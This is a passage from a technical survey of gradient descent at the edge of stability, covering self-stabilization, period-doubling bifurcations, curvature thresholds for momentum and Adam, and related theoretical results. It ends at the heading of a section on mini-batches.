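
The valley floor is the line x = 0, where the sharpness is y. The small number ε sets how steeply the floor slopes, and ζ makes one wall steeper than the other. Gradient descent gives

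xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η(yₜxₜ + 1.5ζxₜ² − ε)

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η(ε − ½xₜ²)

With η = 0.3, the threshold is again 6.67. If ε = 0.01, the weight y rises by about 0.003 per step while x is small, so a run that starts at y = 6 reaches the threshold in roughly 220 steps. There the multiplier for x is −1, so x changes sign at each step. On average, y stops rising once ½x² equals ε, which happens when |x| is about 0.14.

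Three things now happen at different speeds. The weight x changes sign at every step k. The self-stabilization cycle runs on a clock that advances by ε^½ per step, so its time is ε^½·k. Movement along the floor runs on a clock that advances by only ε per step, so its time is ε·k. The equations give these approximate durations for η = 0.3:

| ε | Steady size of the oscillation | Back and forth across the valley | One small self-stabilization cycle | Raising the sharpness by 1 along the floor |
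|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 2 steps | 150 steps | 330 steps |
| 0.001 | 0.045 | 2 steps | 470 steps | 3,300 steps |
| 0.0001 | 0.014 | 2 steps | 1,500 steps | 33,000 steps |

As ε shrinks, the timescales separate and the oscillation narrows. In the limit, only the slow movement remains, with y climbing to 6.67 and staying there, as the central flow predicts. The oscillation and the self-stabilization cycle appear in the next correction, of size ε^½, and follow the same coupled equations that Damian and colleagues found. In this example, the slow movement stops at the threshold. In another of Berthier's examples, the floor is a plane and the stable region is a disk, and the central flow reaches the edge of the disk and then moves along it.

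The expansion also explains why the loops shrink. Each loop almost exactly repeats the previous one, but over the slowest timescale the loops shrink if ζ² is greater than 2/9, as it is when ζ = 1, and grow if ζ² is smaller. Neural networks seem to always behave like the shrinking case when one eigenvalue is at the threshold, and Berthier leaves open which property of their loss causes this.

When two or more eigenvalues are at the threshold, the sharpness keeps fluctuating. At any moment the weights oscillate along a single line, but keeping several eigenvalues from rising further generally requires movement in several directions, so the direction and size of the oscillation have to keep changing. In a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, the fluctuations in sharpness died down while one eigenvalue was at the threshold and grew again when a second reached it.

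Berthier's derivation is formal. It matches terms of the same order in ε and rules out any that would grow without limit, but it does not prove that the expansion converges or bound the error. It also assumes that the slow motion stays in the stable region, which can fail. The prediction fails if −εx is removed from the loss, so that the floor slopes only along y. Each step before the threshold then shrinks x, by half at y = 5 for instance, and nothing offsets the shrinkage. By the time y passes 6.67, x is so small that it takes a long time to grow back, while y keeps increasing. In Berthier's run with ε = 0.03 and ζ = 1, the feedback started very late and was then so strong that the run diverged.

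Self-stabilization therefore requires some disturbance across the valley to amplify. Berthier conjectures that this is true in general and that a slight slope, noise or rounding error can provide the disturbance. Damian and colleagues found the same sensitivity and switched to higher numerical precision at the threshold, since tiny errors matter when x is small.

### Letting the oscillation find its own size

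Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, keeps the oscillation as a variable instead of solving for its variance. The model follows the center w̄ of the oscillation, its direction u and its size x:

dw̄/dt = −½[∇L(w̄ + xu) + ∇L(w̄ − xu)]

dx/dt = (S(w̄) − 2/η) x

Another equation turns u toward the top eigenvector. The center moves according to the average of the gradients on the two walls, which includes the push toward lower sharpness. The oscillation grows when the sharpness is above 2/η and shrinks when it is below. No equation fixes the sharpness at 2/η, so if it stays there, this feedback keeps it there.

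In Marion's tests of Edge Flow, which used four kinds of network on small subsets of CIFAR-10, the sharpness did stay near the threshold. In a convolutional network, it overshot the threshold and then oscillated around it with decreasing size, as it does in gradient descent. The central flow does not reproduce this oscillation because it stops the sharpness at exactly 2/η. Edge Flow also takes less computation than the central flow. Each step requires two gradients and one Hessian-vector product, about three times the work of a gradient descent step, although Marion usually took eight Edge Flow steps for each gradient descent step.

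The gain in accuracy is modest. On the convolutional network, both models predicted the loss well, and their weights were closer to each other's than to gradient descent's. Berthier compared several models of this kind and found that they produce the right loops, but often with the wrong size or timing. Marion's own runs show a similar timing mismatch.

Edge Flow is more useful for explaining the loss spike at the start of the edge of stability. In a small network trained on 400 images, dividing each step into eight shorter ones removed most of the spike but left the self-stabilization intact. Marion concludes that the spike comes from taking too long a step when the gradient suddenly changes direction. Raising the minimum size of the oscillation also reduced the spike and the overshoot, as expected if the delay is the time a tiny disturbance takes to grow. Marion suggests adding a little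 noise along the top eigenvector in large-scale training, but has not tested this.

### What happens along a floor of zero loss

An earlier paper, *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning* (Arora, Li and Panigrahi, 2022), proves a result that covers a much longer stretch of training, though for altered versions of gradient descent. In one version, normalized gradient descent, every step has the same length η, however small the gradient is. Such a run cannot settle at a minimum, because the effective learning rate η/‖∇L‖ grows as the gradient shrinks, until the run becomes unstable. In ordinary training, the run reaches the instability threshold because the sharpness rises instead.

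Large networks usually have many sets of weights that fit the training data perfectly, and the proof assumes that these form a smooth surface of zero loss. For small η, the run first takes on the order of 1/η steps to reach the surface, following gradient flow. It then spends on the order of 1/η² steps jumping back and forth across the surface while drifting along it toward lower sharpness. For example, the loss (1 + x²)y² is zero wherever y = 0, and the sharpness there is 2(1 + x²). The run bounces between positive and negative y while x moves slowly toward 0. Arora and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary gradient descent on the square root of the loss, whose curvature generally becomes infinite at the surface.

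This explains which of many perfect solutions an unstable optimizer ends up near, which the other accounts don't address. But the loss is flat along the surface, so nothing there drives the sharpness up, and the proof doesn't describe the balance that holds sharpness at 2/η while the loss is still falling. The proof also needs a disturbance to keep the oscillation from vanishing, so Arora and colleagues occasionally add random noise of size η¹⁰⁰, although their experiments worked without it.

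### Why the average curvature must be close to 2/η

Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, gets to 2/η by adding up changes in the loss, without any model of the oscillation. Let dₖ be the step that gradient descent takes at step k, and let rₖ be the average curvature along it, with more weight on the part near its start. The gradient equals −dₖ/η, so expanding the loss along the step gives exactly

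L(wₖ₊₁) − L(wₖ) = −½‖dₖ‖²(2/η − rₖ)

The loss falls when rₖ is below 2/η and rises when it is above. Adding this up over K steps leaves only the first and last loss on the left. If E is the sum of all the squared step lengths, and the average of rₖ counts each step in proportion to its squared length, then

average of rₖ = 2/η − 2(L(w₀) − L(w_K))/E

If the loss stays within fixed bounds while E grows without limit, the last term goes to zero and the average approaches 2/η. Litman also shows that rₖ equals the true curvature in the step's direction at some point along the step, so the sharpness at that point is at least rₖ. In a test of four learning rates, each run for 4,000 steps, the average converged to 2/η.

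This argument does not require a cubic approximation, a limit on the number of unstable eigenvalues or a small ε. It explains why the threshold is 2/η for any twice-differentiable loss on which gradient descent keeps taking substantial steps without diverging. It does not show how long the curvature stays near the threshold or how the loss falls during that time.

Litman also argues that the theorem forces training toward 2/η from any starting point, which earlier theories had not explained, but this claim is too strong. On a quadratic with curvature a below 2/η, gradient descent converges, E stays finite and the average of rₖ is never above a. More generally, if rₖ stays below the threshold by a fixed margin, every step lowers the loss, and E stays finite because the loss can't fall below its minimum. So E can grow without limit only if the curvature gets close to the threshold or passes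 it. The theorem doesn't explain why a network's sharpness rises that far, and progressive sharpening is still needed for that.

The theorem also assumes that the loss stays bounded. On a quadratic with curvature a above 2/η, E also grows without limit, but so does the loss, and the average curvature stays at a. Litman observes that steps keep getting longer while the curvature along them is above the threshold, so the curvature cannot stay above it in a run that remains in a bounded region. Self-stabilization gives a reason for the run to stay bounded, since the longer steps push the weights toward lower sharpness.

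## Period doubling when the threshold is crossed

Training at the edge of stability can settle into a period-2 orbit, in which each gradient step moves the weights between a point a on one wall of the valley and a point b on the other. A quadratic loss has such orbits only when the learning rate is exactly at the threshold, and nearby runs don't converge to them. On many other losses, a period-2 orbit exists for a range of learning rates above the threshold and attracts nearby runs. The theory that distinguishes these cases keeps the minimum fixed and treats the learning rate as the control parameter.

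### The flip bifurcation

The multipliers of a fixed point are the factors that multiply small displacements from it at each step. With several variables, they are the eigenvalues of the map's matrix of first derivatives. A flip bifurcation occurs when one multiplier passes through −1 as the control parameter changes, while the others stay below 1 in absolute value. Near a minimum, gradient descent with learning rate η has a multiplier 1 − ηλ for each Hessian eigenvalue λ. If the eigenvalues are all positive and one is larger than the rest, its multiplier is the first to reach −1, when η equals 2 divided by the sharpness. Crossing the stability threshold of such a minimum is therefore a flip bifurcation.

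The multiplier tells us that the minimum stops attracting runs, but not where the runs go instead. That depends on the first Lyapunov coefficient, c. Mulayoff and Stich (2026), in *On the Stability of Nonlinear Dynamics in GD and SGD*, explain that at the critical learning rate, a change of variables turns the motion along the critical direction into

ξₜ₊₁ = −ξₜ + cξₜ³

plus smaller terms. Two steps then take ξ to about ξ − 2cξ³. If c is positive, the cubic term pulls ξ inward. Just above the threshold, the linear term pushes ξ outward near the minimum and the cubic term pulls it back farther out. The two balance at a stable period-2 orbit, and the bifurcation is called supercritical. If c is negative, both terms push outward above the threshold, and nothing nearby stops the growth. This is the subcritical case.

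With a single weight, c takes only a few lines to find. Let z be the displacement from a minimum of f. Expanding the slope f′ to third order and taking two steps at η = 2/f″, the terms in z² cancel, leaving

zₜ₊₂ ≈ zₜ − 2czₜ³, with c = [3(f‴)² − f″f⁗] / 3(f″)²

where all the derivatives are those at the minimum. The denominator is positive, so a stable period-2 orbit appears above the threshold if

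3(f‴)² − f″f⁗ > 0

Chen and Bruna (2023), in *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates*, found this test. They proved that if it holds and f‴ is not zero, every point close enough to the minimum on its flatter side belongs to a period-2 orbit for some learning rate just above the threshold. This shows that the orbits exist, but not that runs converge to them. Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, proved that runs starting near the minimum do converge to the orbit, with the even steps approaching one point and the odd steps the other. Gan calls the quantity in the test the product-stability of the loss.

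The same expansion shows that, slightly above the threshold, each point lies about √((ηf″ − 2)/c) from the minimum. The oscillation therefore grows continuously from zero, and its width doubles when ηf″ − 2 quadruples. Litman proves the same square-root growth for losses with many weights.

### The double well

The loss f(u) = (u² − 1)²/4 has a W-shaped graph, with minima at u = 1 and u = −1 and a hump between them. At u = 1, the second derivative is 2 and the third and fourth are both 6. The minimum therefore loses stability at η = 1, and the test gives 3·36 − 2·6 = 96, which is positive. Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, works out what gradient descent does on this loss at every learning rate. The update is

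uₜ₊₁ = (1 + η)uₜ − ηuₜ³

Suppose that u alternates between a and b near the minimum at 1. Then a = (1 + η)b − ηb³ and b = (1 + η)a − ηa³. Adding these equations and dividing by a + b gives a² − ab + b² = 1. Subtracting them and dividing by a − b gives a² + ab + b² = 1 + 2/η. It follows that

ab = 1/η and (a − b)² = 1 − 1/η

The square is positive only if η is above 1, so the orbit appears exactly where the minimum loses stability. At η = 1.05, the two points are about 1.091 and 0.873. Each is about 0.109 from their midpoint, close to the 0.112 that the square-root formula predicts.

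At this learning rate the threshold 2/η is 1.90, while the curvature is 2.57 at the outer point and 1.29 at the inner one. Hofmann proves that the two curvatures always lie on opposite sides of 2/η. Their mean is only approximately 2/η, but Litman shows that the average curvature along the segment between the points is exactly 2/η for any period-2 orbit. This is because two successive steps cancel only if the slope changes by 2/η times the distance between the points.

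The fourth derivative here is positive, which by itself would make the oscillation grow, but the effect of the third derivative outweighs this. The well is flatter on the side facing the hump, and the oscillation's midpoint shifts that way, from 1 to about 0.982, where the curvature is lower. This is the mechanism of self-stabilization in a single weight.

Whether the orbit attracts nearby runs depends on its own multiplier, the factor by which a small displacement from it changes over two steps. For the double well, this is

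(1 + η − 3ηa²)(1 + η − 3ηb²) = 9 − 2(1 + η)²

At η = 1.05 the multiplier is about 0.6, so a run closes 40% of its remaining distance to the orbit every two steps. The multiplier falls to 0 at η ≈ 1.121, where convergence is fastest, and reaches −1 at η = √5 − 1 ≈ 1.236. The orbit then goes through its own flip bifurcation, and a period-4 orbit replaces it. The period soon doubles again to 8, then 16, and so on, with the gaps between the learning rates where it doubles shrinking geometrically toward a limit of about 1.302. Above that limit the dynamics are chaotic, so two runs that start almost together soon drift apart, except in some ranges of η where runs settle into regular cycles.

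| Learning rate | Long-run behavior from a typical start near a minimum |
|---|---|
| Below 0.828 | Converges to a minimum, with the loss falling at every step |
| 0.828 to 1 | Converges to a minimum, though the loss can rise on the way |
| 1 to 1.236 | Alternates between two points |
| 1.236 to 1.302 | Repeats every 4, 8, 16 or more steps |
| 1.302 to 1.598 | Chaotic inside one well, with ranges of regular cycles |
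| 1.598 to 2 | Same, but can jump between the wells |
| Above 2 | Escapes to infinity |

On this loss, a run settles into a stable period-2 orbit, alternating between two points, only at learning rates up to 24% above the threshold. At twice the threshold learning rate, the run diverges.

### Losses that fail the test

Mulayoff and Stich compare the losses x²/2 + x⁴/4 and x²/2 − x⁴/4. Both have curvature 1 at their minimum, x = 0, so measuring sharpness there cannot distinguish them, and both have a threshold learning rate of 2. At x = 0, the third derivative is zero for both losses, and the fourth is 6 for the first and −6 for the second. The test therefore gives −6 for the first loss and 6 for the second.

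Each step on x²/2 + x⁴/4 multiplies the size of x by η − 1 + ηx². When η is above 2, this factor is greater than 1 and increases with the size of x. At η = 2.1, a run that starts at x = 0.1 reaches a size of 0.14 after three steps, 0.45 after nine and more than 800 after thirteen.

Training on this loss can also diverge just below the threshold. The factor equals 1 when x² = (2 − η)/η, which at η = 1.9 means |x| ≈ 0.23. The points ±0.23 form an unstable period-2 orbit, and any run that starts farther out diverges, even though the minimum is stable. The safe region between these points shrinks to zero as the learning rate approaches 2.

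For x²/2 − x⁴/4, each step near the minimum multiplies the distance from it by η − 1 − ηx², so growth slows as the oscillation gets larger. Above η = 2, the run settles into alternating between ±√(1 − 2/η), which is ±0.22 at η = 2.1. Regis and Chewi obtain the same amplitude from their continuous-time model of the oscillation. As on the double well, higher learning rates bring longer cycles and then chaos, and runs diverge above η = 4. If the learning rate drops below 2 while the run is still oscillating, the run converges to the minimum.

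Stable oscillation is often explained by the loss growing more slowly than a parabola away from the minimum, as x²/2 − x⁴/4 does, though such slow growth isn't necessary. *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation* (2022) proves that gradient descent on one-dimensional losses of this kind converges to a pair of points instead of blowing up. The double well also has a stable orbit, even though it grows faster than a parabola on its outer side.

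Chen and Bruna also give a version of the test for squared error that covers many functions used in neural networks. For a model output g(x) and a target y, the loss (g(x) − y)² passes if g′ ≠ 0 and g′g‴ < 6(g″)² at the solution. They show that tanh, the sigmoid, the exponential and several other functions qualify. A linear g does not, because the loss is then an exact parabola. They also checked the original condition in multi-layer networks trained on handwritten digits and found that it held.

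A loss that fails the test can cause instability even if it is only part of the training objective. Mulayoff and Stich consider training in which each step uses either x²/2 + x⁴/4 or ax²/2, chosen at random, with a between 0 and 1. A linear calculation of the average squared error gives a threshold of 2(1 + a)/(1 + a²), which is 2.4 for a = 0.5. They prove that the expected distance from the minimum nevertheless grows without limit at any learning rate above 2. Most runs that start near the minimum still converge quickly at a learning rate of 2.2, because the quartic loss multiplies a small error by −1.2 and the other loss multiplies it by −0.1. The expectation diverges because of rare runs in which the quartic loss is chosen many times in a row.

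### More than one weight

With many weights, the oscillation along the steepest direction v can push the other weights somewhere flatter. Mulayoff and Stich prove that a stable period-2 orbit exists just above the threshold exactly when

3 Σᵢ (D³L[v, v, vᵢ])²/λᵢ > D⁴L[v, v, v, v]

Here the vᵢ are the Hessian's eigenvectors, including v itself, and the λᵢ are their eigenvalues. D³L[v, v, vᵢ] is the rate at which the curvature along v changes as the weights move along vᵢ, and D⁴L[v, v, v, v] is the loss's fourth derivative along v. With one weight, the condition reduces to Chen and Bruna's test. Dividing by λᵢ gives the flattest directions the most influence, because the same push moves the weights farther along them.

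For example, consider the loss

L(x₁, x₂) = ½x₁² + x₂²/10 + βx₁²x₂ + x₁⁴/10

The steep direction is x₁, with curvature 1. If x₂ stays at zero, the loss along x₁ is ½x₁² + x₁⁴/10, which fails the one-weight test. But the curvature along x₁ near the valley floor is 1 + 2βx₂, and an oscillation in x₁ pushes x₂ in whichever direction lowers this curvature. This changes the condition to 60β² > 2.4, or |β| > 0.2. Simulated runs settled into a period-2 orbit when |β| was above 0.2 and diverged when it was below.

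A loss that passes the one-weight test along v has a stable orbit, but passing is not necessary, contrary to what Chen and Bruna had suggested. The loss in the example fails the test for every β and can still have a stable orbit, because other directions can make up for the failure.

The theorem assumes that every λᵢ is positive, which makes the minimum an isolated point. Mulayoff and Stich note that this often holds when training penalizes large weights. Without such a penalty, large networks usually have surfaces of minima, along which some λᵢ are zero and the formula would divide by zero. In those directions nothing stops the weights, so the oscillation keeps pushing them.

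### Sliding toward a flatter minimum

A simple loss with a continuous set of minima is L(x, y) = l(xy), where x and y are weights and l is a one-variable loss. If l has a minimum at z\*, every point on the hyperbola xy = z\* is a minimum of L. The sharpness there is l″(z\*)(x² + y²), so it is lowest where the weights are equal in size and has no upper limit. With l(z) = (z² − 1)²/4, the sharpness is 4 at the minimum (1, 1) and about 200 at the minimum (10, 0.1).

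In *Product-Stability*, Gan follows the product z = xy and the sum of squares s = x² + y². For small η and large s, z moves almost as if gradient descent were running on l alone with a learning rate of ηs. A run that starts near a slightly too sharp minimum therefore soon reaches the period-2 orbit of l for that learning rate. Meanwhile, the two weights obey an exact rule:

xₜ₊₁² − yₜ₊₁² = (xₜ² − yₜ²)(1 − η²l′(zₜ)²)

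While z oscillates, l′(z) isn't zero, so the difference between the squares shrinks. The sum s slowly shrinks too, lowering the sharpness and narrowing the orbit. Once the sharpness is below 2/η, the oscillation dies out and the run converges to a minimum. Gradient descent on l with a single weight and a learning rate fixed at the starting value of ηs would have oscillated forever.

Gan proves convergence for every sufficiently smooth l that passes the test, provided that the learning rate is small and the run starts near a minimum whose sharpness is slightly above 2/η. If the start isn't too close to the threshold, the final sharpness is approximately

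2/η − 3l″(z\*)⁴η/α

where α is the product-stability of l at z\*. The result is slightly below the threshold because the sharpness continues to fall while the last of the oscillation fades. For the double-well l and η = 0.01, the formula gives 199.995. Gan shows that the proof covers cross-entropy for two classes, as well as most of the special losses that earlier proofs had handled one at a time.

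Three years earlier, Song and Yun (2023), in *Trajectory Alignment*, had found the same slide in actual networks. In their main experiments, each network learned a single training example. They plotted each run using two numbers. One was the error p, the network's output minus its target. The other was

q = 2/(η‖∇h‖²)

where ∇h is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. When the error is zero, ‖∇h‖² is the sharpness, so q = 1 marks the stability threshold and lower values of q mean that the network is too sharp. For small η, the error follows

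pₜ₊₁ ≈ pₜ − 2ℓ′(pₜ)/qₜ

where ℓ is the loss as a function of the error. If q were constant, this would be a one-dimensional map with a flip bifurcation at q = 1. Song and Yun mainly used log(cosh p), which looks like a parabola near zero and a straight line far away. Its period-2 orbit is ±p, where tanh(p)/p = q. At q = 0.9, for example, the error alternates between about 0.58 and −0.58.

They trained networks of two to ten layers from different random weights. Whenever a run entered the edge of stability, its error soon reached the same curve, tanh(p)/p = q, and followed it toward the point p = 0, q = 1, where the network fits its example with a sharpness of almost exactly 2/η. The match was closer in networks with 256 units per layer than in those with 64. In a toy model with another activation function, the run first repeated every four steps and later every two, going through the period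 doublings in reverse.

Song and Yun also report alignment in wide and deep networks trained on real-world data, but their proofs cover only two-layer linear networks and a single nonlinear neuron, each with one training example. With only one example, the error is a single number, so a one-dimensional map can describe a network with thousands of weights. The proofs do not show that the thousands of errors from a larger training set would oscillate together.

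### A surface of minima

In *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, Gan extends the analysis from a hyperbola of minima to a general surface of minima. The motion splits into a part across the surface and a part along it. The part across the surface undergoes a flip bifurcation, and c again determines whether the oscillation is stable. The formula for c is Mulayoff and Stich's, with the flat directions left out of the sum. Along the surface, the push that causes self-stabilization moves the weights by about −ηp² times the gradient of the sharpness every two steps, where p is the size of the oscillation. The weights therefore drift toward flatter minima.

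The main theorem concerns a particular minimum w\* and a learning rate of exactly 2 divided by the sharpness at w\*. It requires that:

- the loss has continuous fourth derivatives;
- at every minimum on the surface, only one eigenvalue equals the sharpness;
- at every minimum, the loss is flat to second order only along the surface;
- c is positive at w\*;
- the sharpness changes as one moves along the surface away from w\*.

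Under these conditions, gradient descent converges to some minimum on the surface from anywhere close enough to w\*. The descent lemma cannot show this, because its guarantee vanishes at the threshold. The sharpness varies along the surface, so the region around w\* includes minima on both sides of the threshold. The theorem therefore covers some runs that start near a minimum that is slightly too sharp. In these runs, the oscillation moves the weights along the surface until they reach a minimum that is flat enough.

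The formula for c also applies to the loss ½(xy − 4)², which the proof for l(xy) does not cover because l is a parabola and its product-stability is zero. For this loss, c is positive at every minimum because multiplying the weights bends the valley. The left side of Mulayoff and Stich's inequality exceeds the right by 96x²y²/(x² + y²)², which is 24 at the flattest minimum, x = y = 2. This difference is close to zero when the weights are very unequal, so the protection against a growing oscillation is much weaker there.

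Gan's claim that the assumptions are general enough to apply directly to real deep networks seems too strong. In real networks, several eigenvalues often reach the threshold together, which leaves no single direction for the flip. The theorem also covers only runs that start near a minimum, whereas training usually reaches the threshold while the loss is still far from its lowest value and progressive sharpening is still increasing the sharpness. Gan reports evidence that c is positive in fully connected networks but has no theory to explain why.

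### Linear networks and the route to chaos

*Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training* (Kalra, He and Barkeshli, 2023) studies a two-layer linear network that learns a single example with squared error. Even when the network has many weights, the error and the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues are enough to describe its training completely. That sum closely follows the sharpness. Depending on the starting weights and how they are scaled, the model reproduces the early fall in sharpness, progressive sharpening, catapults and the edge of stability.

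Suppose the input has length 1, the target is y and the effective width (a number that sets the scale of the output) is 1. The flattest solution with zero loss then has a sharpness of 2y, so no solution is stable once the learning rate η exceeds 1/y. A run above this rate that doesn't diverge ends up oscillating with its two layers in balance. In that state, rescaling the weights turns the update into the double-well map with a learning rate of ηy. For y = 2, the oscillation begins at η = 0.5 and switches to period 4 at about η = 0.618. Simulations of the full model show further period doublings and chaos, and runs diverge above about η = 0.8.

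To see whether real training does the same, Kalra and colleagues trained larger networks at many learning rates and recorded the sharpness late in training. A two-layer linear network trained on 5,000 random examples showed a clear series of period doublings. In the same kind of network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the sharpness instead filled dense bands and fluctuated slowly over many steps, although faster oscillations like those of period doubling began to appear at higher learning rates. Convolutional networks and ResNets trained on images also produced dense bands.

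Part of the difference comes from the data. Random data varies about equally in all directions, whereas in images a few directions account for most of the variation and the rest decreases as a power law. When Kalra and colleagues gave random inputs this uneven spread, dense bands replaced the clean doublings. Nonlinearity has a similar effect, since nonlinear networks showed bands on artificial tasks where linear ones showed period doubling. The simple model also leaves out an essential feature of real training, which is that a network can keep improving in directions that are still stable. In the model, the oscillation takes up nearly all the degrees of freedom, so the loss just goes up and down.

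In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues (2025) examined networks with several directions that can become unstable one by one. They trained a product of L matrices to equal a target matrix. Any matrix can be broken down into separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value. Under their assumptions, the network learns each direction independently. A direction with singular value σ has curvature Lσ^(2−2/L) at the flattest solution, so it has its own threshold learning rate.

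In a two-layer network with singular values of 5, 4.5 and 1, the curvatures are 10, 9 and 2, so the learning-rate thresholds are 0.2, 0.222 and 1. At a learning rate of 0.21, only the strongest direction alternates between two values. At 0.23, the two strongest do, and the weakest still converges. Ghosh and colleagues prove that only a few strong directions oscillate and that the learning rate determines how many. In a three-layer network, they observed the full series of period doublings as the learning rate increased. Hofmann finds the same series of thresholds in wide linear networks and shows that the best learning rate can lie above the lowest threshold. Exceeding that threshold makes the strongest direction somewhat less accurate but speeds up learning in the others.

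Oscillation also makes the layers' singular values more equal. Under gradient flow, the difference between the squared singular values of two layers stays constant. Ghosh and colleagues prove that gradient descent shrinks this difference toward zero if the initial weights are small and the learning rate is between the threshold and √2 times the threshold. The flattest solution has equal singular values across layers, so oscillation again moves the weights toward lower sharpness. If even that solution is too sharp for the learning rate, the oscillation never stops.

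### Why this is not a Hopf bifurcation

Many vibrations are self-excited, meaning they start without a rhythmic push from outside, as when a steady wind makes an aircraft wing flutter or a steady bow makes a violin string sound. The usual mathematical account of them is the Hopf bifurcation, in which a resting state of a continuous-time system becomes unstable and a repeating cycle replaces it. This requires a pair of complex eigenvalues, μ ± iω, where μ determines whether a disturbance grows or fades and ω determines how fast it oscillates. The bifurcation happens when μ passes through zero. *A dynamical system for prioritizing and coordinating motivations* (2017) uses it to show how a deadlock between competing motivations can turn into a steady cycle.

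Gradient flow cannot oscillate like this. Near a minimum, its eigenvalues are the Hessian's with the sign reversed. The Hessian is symmetric, so these are real, and a displacement along any eigenvector shrinks without changing sign. Cycles are impossible farther away too, because gradient flow lowers the loss whenever the gradient isn't zero and so can never return to a point it has left.

In the Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, the version of the Hopf bifurcation for iterated maps, a pair of complex multipliers reaches size 1. The state then circles the fixed point on a closed curve, generally without repeating after a whole number of steps. In *Subthreshold oscillations in a map-based neuron model*, small oscillations begin this way before the model neuron starts to fire. Plain gradient descent has only the real multipliers 1 − ηλ. At a minimum with positive curvatures, raising η from zero moves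 them down from 1, so the minimum can lose stability only when one of them reaches −1.

Momentum makes complex multipliers possible, because the state now includes the previous step as well as the weights. With Polyak momentum β, the two multipliers for a direction with curvature λ solve

m² − (1 + β − ηλ)m + β = 0

The product of the two multipliers is β. If they are complex, each has size √β, which is less than 1, so the resulting spiral always decays. Stability ends only when a real multiplier reaches −1, at ηλ = 2 + 2β. Cohen and colleagues used this threshold for momentum, and crossing it is again a flip.

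The two kinds of oscillation also respond differently to a change in step size. The frequency of a fluttering wing depends on properties such as its mass and stiffness, and a simulation with shorter time steps reproduces the same flutter more accurately. The oscillation that begins at 2/η always repeats every two steps, whatever their size. Because the finite step causes this oscillation, halving the learning rate at a fixed minimum whose sharpness is just above the threshold makes it disappear.

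## The threshold under mini-batches, Adam and language-model pretraining

Language models usually train on mini-batches with Adam, an optimizer that averages past gradients and gives every weight its own step size. Both features change the threshold. Mini-batches make it less clear which curvature the threshold applies to.

### Momentum and Adam

When a run oscillates at the threshold, the gradient along the steepest direction alternates between g and −g. Polyak momentum adds up the current and past gradients with weights 1, β, β² and so on, so they partly cancel, and their sum is g(1 − β + β² − …) = g/(1 + β). Each step is therefore shorter than a plain gradient step by a factor of 1 + β, which raises the threshold by the same factor, from 2/η to (2 + 2β)/η.

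Nesterov momentum gives the newest gradient extra weight. Its step is g plus β times the Polyak sum, which comes to g(1 + 2β)/(1 + β). This is longer than a plain gradient step, so the threshold is lower than 2/η:

Nesterov threshold = (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η)

*The Road Taken* extends this calculation to any optimizer that combines past gradients in fixed proportions. Some of these optimizers first become unstable through an oscillation with a period longer than two steps.

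Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so weights with large gradients take smaller steps relative to their gradients. This rescaling is a form of preconditioning.

For example, take the quadratic with curvatures 20 and 1, L(x, y) = 10x² + ½y². Suppose the gradient is typically about 10 for x and 0.5 for y, so Adam divides by those numbers. Ignoring momentum, each step multiplies x by 1 − 20η/10 and y by 1 − η/0.5, which both equal 1 − 2η. The rescaled loss has a curvature of 2 in both directions, so training is stable up to a learning rate of 1, compared with 0.1 without the rescaling.

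For a network with many weights, let P be the diagonal matrix of Adam's divisors and H the Hessian. The preconditioned sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of P^(−½)HP^(−½). Adam's average of past gradients raises the threshold further. It gives the newest gradient a weight of 1 − β₁, so alternating gradients average to (1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁) times their size. At the usual β₁ = 0.9 this factor is 1/19, so the threshold for preconditioned sharpness is 38/η.

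This calculation treats the divisors as fixed, but in training they change with the gradients. If the typical gradient for x shrinks from 10 to 1, the preconditioned curvature along x rises from 2 to 20, even though the loss has the same shape. Preconditioned sharpness can therefore rise because the loss gets sharper or because the gradients get smaller. Adam also rescales each weight separately. If the valley lies at 45 degrees to the two weights, both weights have equally large gradients and the same divisor, so one direction remains 20 times as steep as the other.

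Language-model training usually adds weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) shows that a decay strength of γ changes Adam's threshold to (2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁). The correction is tiny in practice, lowering the threshold from 38,000 to about 37,998 when η = 0.001 and γ = 0.1.

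### Offsets between optimizers

These formulas are exact for a quadratic with fixed divisors. *The Road Taken* tests how well they predict where real training settles, using a fully connected tanh network on CIFAR-10 and thirteen full-batch optimizers at five learning rates each. It divides the measured sharpness, preconditioned where necessary, by the optimizer's predicted threshold, so a ratio of 1 means the prediction is correct.

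| Optimizer | Median ratio of measured sharpness to predicted threshold |
|---|---|
| Polyak momentum | 0.95 |
| Adam | 0.96 |
| AdamW (Adam with weight decay) | 0.97 |
| Plain gradient descent, from the lowest to the highest rate | 0.90, 1.13, 1.25, 1.48, 1.62 |
| Gradient descent with two momentum averages | up to 2.65 |
| AdaGrad | 1.42 at a rate of 0.01, 21.07 at 0.1 |

The predictions work well for the most widely used optimizers. They are worst for AdaGrad, which divides each weight's gradient by the square root of the sum of its past squared gradients. At high learning rates, sharpness settles well above 2/η even under plain gradient descent. A missing correction for momentum or preconditioning cannot explain this, because plain gradient descent uses neither.

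The explanation in *The Road Taken* is that sharpness measures curvature in the most curved direction, while the optimizer may be moving in another one. The paper proposes measuring curvature along the actual step instead. Its measure starts from the drop in loss that the slope alone predicts and gives the fraction of that drop that curvature cancels, so a value of 1 means that the step leaves the loss unchanged. The median value was at most about 1 for every optimizer tested.

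The new measure removes the offsets, but largely because of how it is defined. For plain gradient descent, it is the average curvature along the step, divided by 2/η. By Litman's argument, this average must approach 2/η in any long run that keeps taking substantial steps while its loss stays bounded. The same argument applies to other optimizers. A value near 1 therefore gives little information about the shape of the loss, and it does not explain why AdaGrad can tolerate a preconditioned sharpness 21 times its threshold.

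### Why sharpness settles lower with mini-batches

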